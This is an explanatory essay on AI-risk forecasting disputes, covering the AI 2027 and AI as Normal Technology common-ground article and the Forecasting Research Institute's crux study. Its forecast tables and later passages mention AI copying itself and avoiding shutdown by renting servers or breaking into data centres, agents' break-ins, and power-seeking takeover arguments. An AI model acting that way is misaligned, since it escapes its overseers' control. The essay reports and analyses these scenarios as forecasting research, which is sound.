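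*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in November, presents eleven points of agreement between the two sides. In July, people from both sides had attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted an article from his conversations with them, and both teams rewrote it until it matched what they believed.

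They began by defining their main term, "strong AGI", as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. According to the article in Asterisk, each side then accepted something readers might not have expected it to.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. When AI automated part of AI research, the parts not yet automated would limit the pace, and progress would speed up only moderately. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, each two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*.

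Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within ten years. They expected AI to soon match or beat experts on most existing tests, but thought this would be weak evidence of whether it could replace people at work. They also accepted that alignment was unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

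The table shows what they still disputed.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI come about? | Companies automate AI research and progress speeds up sharply | Systems improve through long experience in the real world, which limits the pace |
| What would stop AI from rapidly improving itself? | Perhaps nothing, once it does all the research | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data |
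| How much do tests show? | Some are important evidence of how close automated research is | Very little about real jobs |
| Can people control very capable AI without solving alignment? | Other controls will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman | Other controls can do much of the work |

The second question comes close to a crux that both sides accept. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. If AI took over the research and progress hardly changed, that would count heavily against *AI 2027*. Neither the Munk Debate nor the written debate on a pause produced anything as clear.

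If Kokotajlo and his colleagues are right, the answer may come too late for a government to act on it. Earlier evidence is harder to use. According to METR, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before, but both sides had already expected some acceleration from partial automation.

A reader of the Asterisk article asked what observable evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. His example was AI handling 60% to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027, while people still supplied the creative ideas. Both sides could learn something before the most dangerous stage if they wrote down beforehand what they would conclude from that result. Otherwise, each could say afterward that it had expected the result all along.

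All five authors, on both sides of the debate, expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast looks far too cautious, because Kestin and Soares were already citing new contributions by AI to theoretical physics in March 2026.

The authors agreed that developers should be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that governments needed more technical experts. They also agreed that a secret burst of rapid AI self-improvement would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. These measures resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed ten months later. They would help people notice if AI was advancing dangerously fast, but the authors did not say in the article whether anyone should slow it down.

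The disagreement about self-improvement does not settle that question either. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI building its own successors would go far, so they could accept a ban on it without expecting to lose much, or they could oppose the ban as a needless power for the government to hold. Finding out would require asking them about the policy separately from the forecast. The authors planned to keep working together on ways to measure which of their two predicted futures was approaching.

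## Collaborations that make opponents forecast

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that self-improving AI would count in favour of one side, but never said how much it would change anyone's view. In a forecasting collaboration, opponents must quantify this. Each says how likely an event is and what they would believe if it happened, and anyone can then work out whether the event would bring their views closer together.

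The Forecasting Research Institute ran the main experiment of this kind on AI risk in 2023. The experiment followed a larger tournament in which experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and followed the four stages of discussion that Hadshar describes. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to share arguments that would persuade the others.

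The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Their median estimates for a catastrophe of any kind due to AI were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every danger, but the two groups disagreed most about AI, even though they often agreed about what it would do in the next few years.

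Readers offered opposite explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. A participant who commented on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism. If either was right, longer and better discussion should have brought the groups together.

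### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute tested this with 22 people, eleven sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and the organisers picked them for their well-argued forecasts and willingness to cooperate. Nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers expected the concerned group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of that group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject, and the search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

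The collaboration ran through April and May 2023:

1. Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.
2. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.
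3. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or would not happen by 2030. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the best into precise questions.
4. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, 33 in all. They estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.
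5. They spent about an hour on each of the four most promising questions and wrote out their reasons.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for AI risk, and most attended three sessions with experts on it. The study was therefore a good test of whether sceptics would change their minds once they knew the arguments, but a weaker test of whether the concerned group would.

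### How to measure a crux

Participants did not say what they would believe if an event failed to happen, but their other answers imply it. Write p for someone's current estimate of the risk, e for the chance they give the event, p₁ for their estimate if it happens and p₀ for their estimate if it doesn't. Consistency requires

p = e · p₁ + (1 − e) · p₀

Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, would raise it to 30% if event E happened, and gives E a 20% chance. Cases with E then contribute 6 percentage points (20% of 30%) to A's 10%. The other 4 points come from the 80% of cases without E, so A must put the risk at 5% if E does not happen. Suppose B puts the risk at 1%, would raise it to 2% if E happened, and also gives E a 20% chance. B must then put the risk at 0.75% if E does not happen.

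| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| E happens | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| E does not happen | 5% | 0.75% | 4.25 points |

E matters a great deal to A, but it does not settle the dispute. The gap triples if E happens and halves if it doesn't, and the average weighted by the probability of each case is still exactly 9 points. Whenever two people agree on how likely an event is, and one will be more worried than the other whether or not it happens, the gap they should expect after learning the outcome is the same, in percentage points, as the gap they have now.

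Rosenberg and colleagues use one measure for how much a question would inform a single person and another for how much it would close a gap. The first, value of information, starts from how uncertain someone is. A standard formula for this is

H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is sure either way. The value of a question is the uncertainty it should remove on average:

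H(p) − e · H(p₁) − (1 − e) · H(p₀)

Dividing this by H(p) compares the question with an oracle who reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. E is worth about 14% as much as the oracle to A and 2% as much to B.

The second measure is value of discrimination. If two people hold p and q, their disagreement is

(p − q) · log[ p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) ]

This measure of disagreement adds up what each would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's number if the other were right. A question's value is how much it is expected to reduce the disagreement, using a compromise between their two estimates of the event's chance. Because the measure uses a logarithm, it depends on ratios as well as differences, so a sceptic's move from 0.1% to 1% affects the result. By this measure, E increases the disagreement between A and B by about 10%.

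In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a nearly perfect crux, by contrast, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Their estimates differ so much only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they should converge in 2030, when both know whether it happened.

### How far the groups moved

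Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were paying attention, so much of the movement might have happened even if the two groups had never met.

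Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that participants had simply misunderstood each other. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's case closely matched that group's own, and vice versa. Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument well without seeing why others find it persuasive.

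Such small changes in belief may be normal for adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration*, Isch (2026) surveyed scholars who had completed a joint study with an opponent. Isch classified about 34% of the answers as reporting that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% as reporting no change, and 41% as complicated. The usual outcome was a better understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. The survey did not include people whose collaborations had collapsed, so the true record is probably worse.

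Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, arguing that such projects are rare, don't overcome their participants' biases, and often end with opponents agreeing only that more research is needed. That criticism partly fits the 2023 study, in which neither side won. But the participants also produced a list of dated forecasts, most of which anyone can check in 2030.

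### The best cruxes

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the groups started at 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
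| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Countries enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from a shift among superforecasters, and concerned participants from a shift among alignment researchers. A shift among alignment researchers would not change the median sceptic's view. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, good new evidence must have persuaded them, and doubt that participants were merely deferring.

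The question about alignment researchers' views was also the one most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. If the researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would move closer to the sceptics' view. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned group would become somewhat more worried while the sceptics' views would stay the same.

The question about METR did most to bring people together. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through one pair under the aliases Blake and Yael:

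| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. A compromise between their forecasts gives a positive finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points.

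The best crux in the study would close about a twentieth of the gap, mainly if years passed without dangerous abilities, which would reassure Yael a little. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold to 1%, but they hardly expected one. In the concerned group, some thought a positive finding would mean that danger was closer, while others found it encouraging that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

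In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI models might start copying themselves across the internet within months, which makes the sceptics' 1% forecast look low. But the wording is open to interpretation. An AI system could avoid being shut down by renting servers from several companies, or by breaking into a secure data centre and hiding there, which would be much harder. A sceptic might accept that the first had happened and be no more worried.

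The answers to six questions, including some that come up often in public argument, would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group. One was whether American growth would be fast. Another was whether the US government would require AI systems to pass tests before release, which the concerned group thought 80% likely and the sceptics 10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that short-term events explain little of the disagreement, about 5–10% for any one question. Several questions together might explain more. If ten unrelated questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. The study's questions overlap, so the real total would be lower, but nobody knows by how much because participants never gave forecasts for several events happening at once.

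### What the pause forecast can and cannot tell a government

In the table, the concerned group's median falls from 25% to 9% if there is an international pause. Most participants were describing the kind of world in which a pause happens, so the 16-point drop doesn't measure the benefit of the pause itself. If the major powers agreed on a six-month pause and enforced it, they would also be taking the danger seriously and cooperating, and both would lower the risk even if the pause achieved nothing.

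The same problem can make a helpful policy look harmful. Governments might adopt strict AI rules only after something frightening happens. A forecaster could therefore estimate a higher risk in a world with strict rules while believing that the rules themselves reduce it.

A government deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what the delay itself would do. Organisers could ask participants to imagine that governments imposed a pause for an unrelated reason, such as an electricity shortage, and to estimate the risk with and without the pause. The difference would be the reduction in risk needed for the break-even rule. The 2023 study, which was designed to explain a disagreement about danger, did not include this question.

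### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also surveyed everyone about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The medians were:

| When a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
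| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. The groups disagreed mostly about when it would come. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

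The sceptics' reasons for expecting a delay of centuries included that some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that robots might improve more slowly than software. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

Some of the agreement comes from the broader definition. The concerned group's final median was more than 150 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for the wider set of bad outcomes by the same date. Many sceptics thought AI could do terrible harm but found it hard to believe that it would kill nearly everyone.

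Timing matters for the dispute over slowing AI, because people who expect the danger in 2300 can leave most precautions to later generations. Yet several sceptics found their own risk estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

Under the break-even rule, that last claim is too strong for a voter who cares only about people alive today. A year's delay would have to remove about three-quarters of a 1% extinction risk to be worthwhile for him, but only a small part of a 25% risk. The claim is much closer to true for a voter who cares mainly about the distant future.

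### The organisers' explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues ruled out simple misunderstanding and most short-term events as explanations for the disagreement. They point instead to differing views on the timing of advanced AI, whether AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

Sceptics accepted that an AI system could have dangerous goals but saw no reason to expect such goals among the many it might have. Some also thought that a system trained on human writing would pick up human values. Concerned participants replied that very different goals could all lead an AI to take control of resources people need, even if it hated no one.

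These arguments rested on different habits of reasoning. Sceptics tended to treat extinction as the end of a long chain of events. If it takes four steps and each has a 50% chance, the risk is about 6%. Concerned participants often applied the same arithmetic to survival, which puts the risk at about 94% if four things must go right. One of them called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

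The two groups also relied on different precedents. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that people have survived every technology so far. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would destroy humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

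This may be why the debate about AI so often repeats itself. A concerned participant might argue in detail that AI would seek power, and a sceptic might answer that detailed arguments about the distant future are usually wrong. More detail would not help, because the sceptic objects to the method. Sceptics said they would take demonstrations more seriously, and the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents are the sort of evidence that many of them thought was missing in 2023.

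### Twenty-two people

With eleven people in a group, the median is one person's answer. Some questions had missing answers, and most forecasts took ten minutes. The organisers found that chance could explain the order of many of the cruxes, though the ranking of a few at the top, such as the one about alignment researchers, was fairly robust.

The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed strongly. Someone who put the risk at 3% fitted neither group, although people in the middle may be the easiest to persuade. The study therefore can't show how common either view is, and it may make disagreement look harder to resolve than it usually is. The choice of concerned participants also depended partly on a funder that had long treated AI risk as a priority.

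The organisers could reply that they were looking for the reasons behind strong disagreement and so needed participants who strongly disagreed. A larger study would have had trouble getting 80 hours from each participant. Critics of the tournament had also complained that nobody there could make a strong case for AI risk, so it made sense to let people who took the risk seriously recommend who should make that case.

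### Forecasts that nobody can score

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to use it. Most research on forecasting skill covers events up to two years away. Rosenberg and colleagues cite some evidence that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on certain questions, but the experts' accuracy falls sharply over that period.

Even in 2100, the outcome would do little to show which group was right. Nobody could compare the forecasts if humanity had died out, and survival would only slightly favour the sceptics, who gave it a probability of 99.88%, compared with the concerned group's 80%. If civilisation survives, a reader who initially trusted the two groups equally should be only about 56% confident in the sceptics.

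One way around this is to see who forecasts better on questions that resolve sooner, and trust them more on the later ones. The tournament has begun to make this possible, since 38 of its 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

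| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected all of them. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They are best read as a single large underestimate of AI progress by the superforecasters.

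The advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups, especially the experts, were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The average participant was no more accurate than simple forecasts that assumed either no change or a continuation of existing trends. This supports the sceptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly, though the results on the AI questions support the concerned group's reply that AI is an exception.

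Accurate short-run forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore treats the results as weak evidence about whose long-range estimates to trust. One possible reason for the pattern is that few participants in the 2023 collaboration saw ordinary progress in AI as a crux, so someone could be badly wrong about a mathematics test and keep the same estimate of the risk. But a sceptic who had expected danger to come late because progress would be slow should now expect it sooner, since progress was not slow.

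Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for several tests in 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the best result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. Regular short-term forecasts could therefore give governments some warning, even if forecasts for 2100 remain guesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel now asks experts and superforecasters for new predictions every month. The institute has also begun to repeat old questions so that readers can see who has changed their mind, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains.

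### Letting AI help opponents collaborate

The 2023 study took eight weeks, dozens of moderated calls and more than a thousand hours of participants' time. Language models could do some of this work. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* that they had used language models to help two camps of psychologists settle a dispute. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate how many belong to minorities. The camps disagreed about whether the error is larger when the faces belong to groups that are also minorities where the viewer lives.

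The models extracted each camp's claims, identified where they conflicted and drafted experiments to decide between them. The researchers improved the drafts, published their plans and then ran two experiments. The error was indeed larger for local minorities, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so the psychologists might have reached the same result on their own.

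Their dispute was also much easier to settle because an experiment could answer it, whereas no experiment can show whether AI will destroy civilisation by 2100. Researchers can test some of the underlying claims, such as whether models trained in a certain way try to avoid being shut down, and AI could help opponents find the ones that both sides would accept as evidence. It could also suggest better cruxes than people found in 2023 and check whether a participant's forecasts contradict each other.

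There is some evidence that AI can help individuals too. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found that people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after a single AI system advised them. Even people who initially doubted the mainstream view became somewhat more accurate. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because they already knew which claims were true. With a forecast for 2100, nobody could tell whether the AI had corrected people or misled them.

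Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make a collaboration seem fairer. That would be harder in a dispute about AI itself, because the most capable models come from companies that have a great deal of money at stake, and some concerned participants would suspect the model of having its own aims. Opponents could reduce the concern about company interests by using models from several developers and publishing all the output, but whether models have their own aims is part of what they disagree about.
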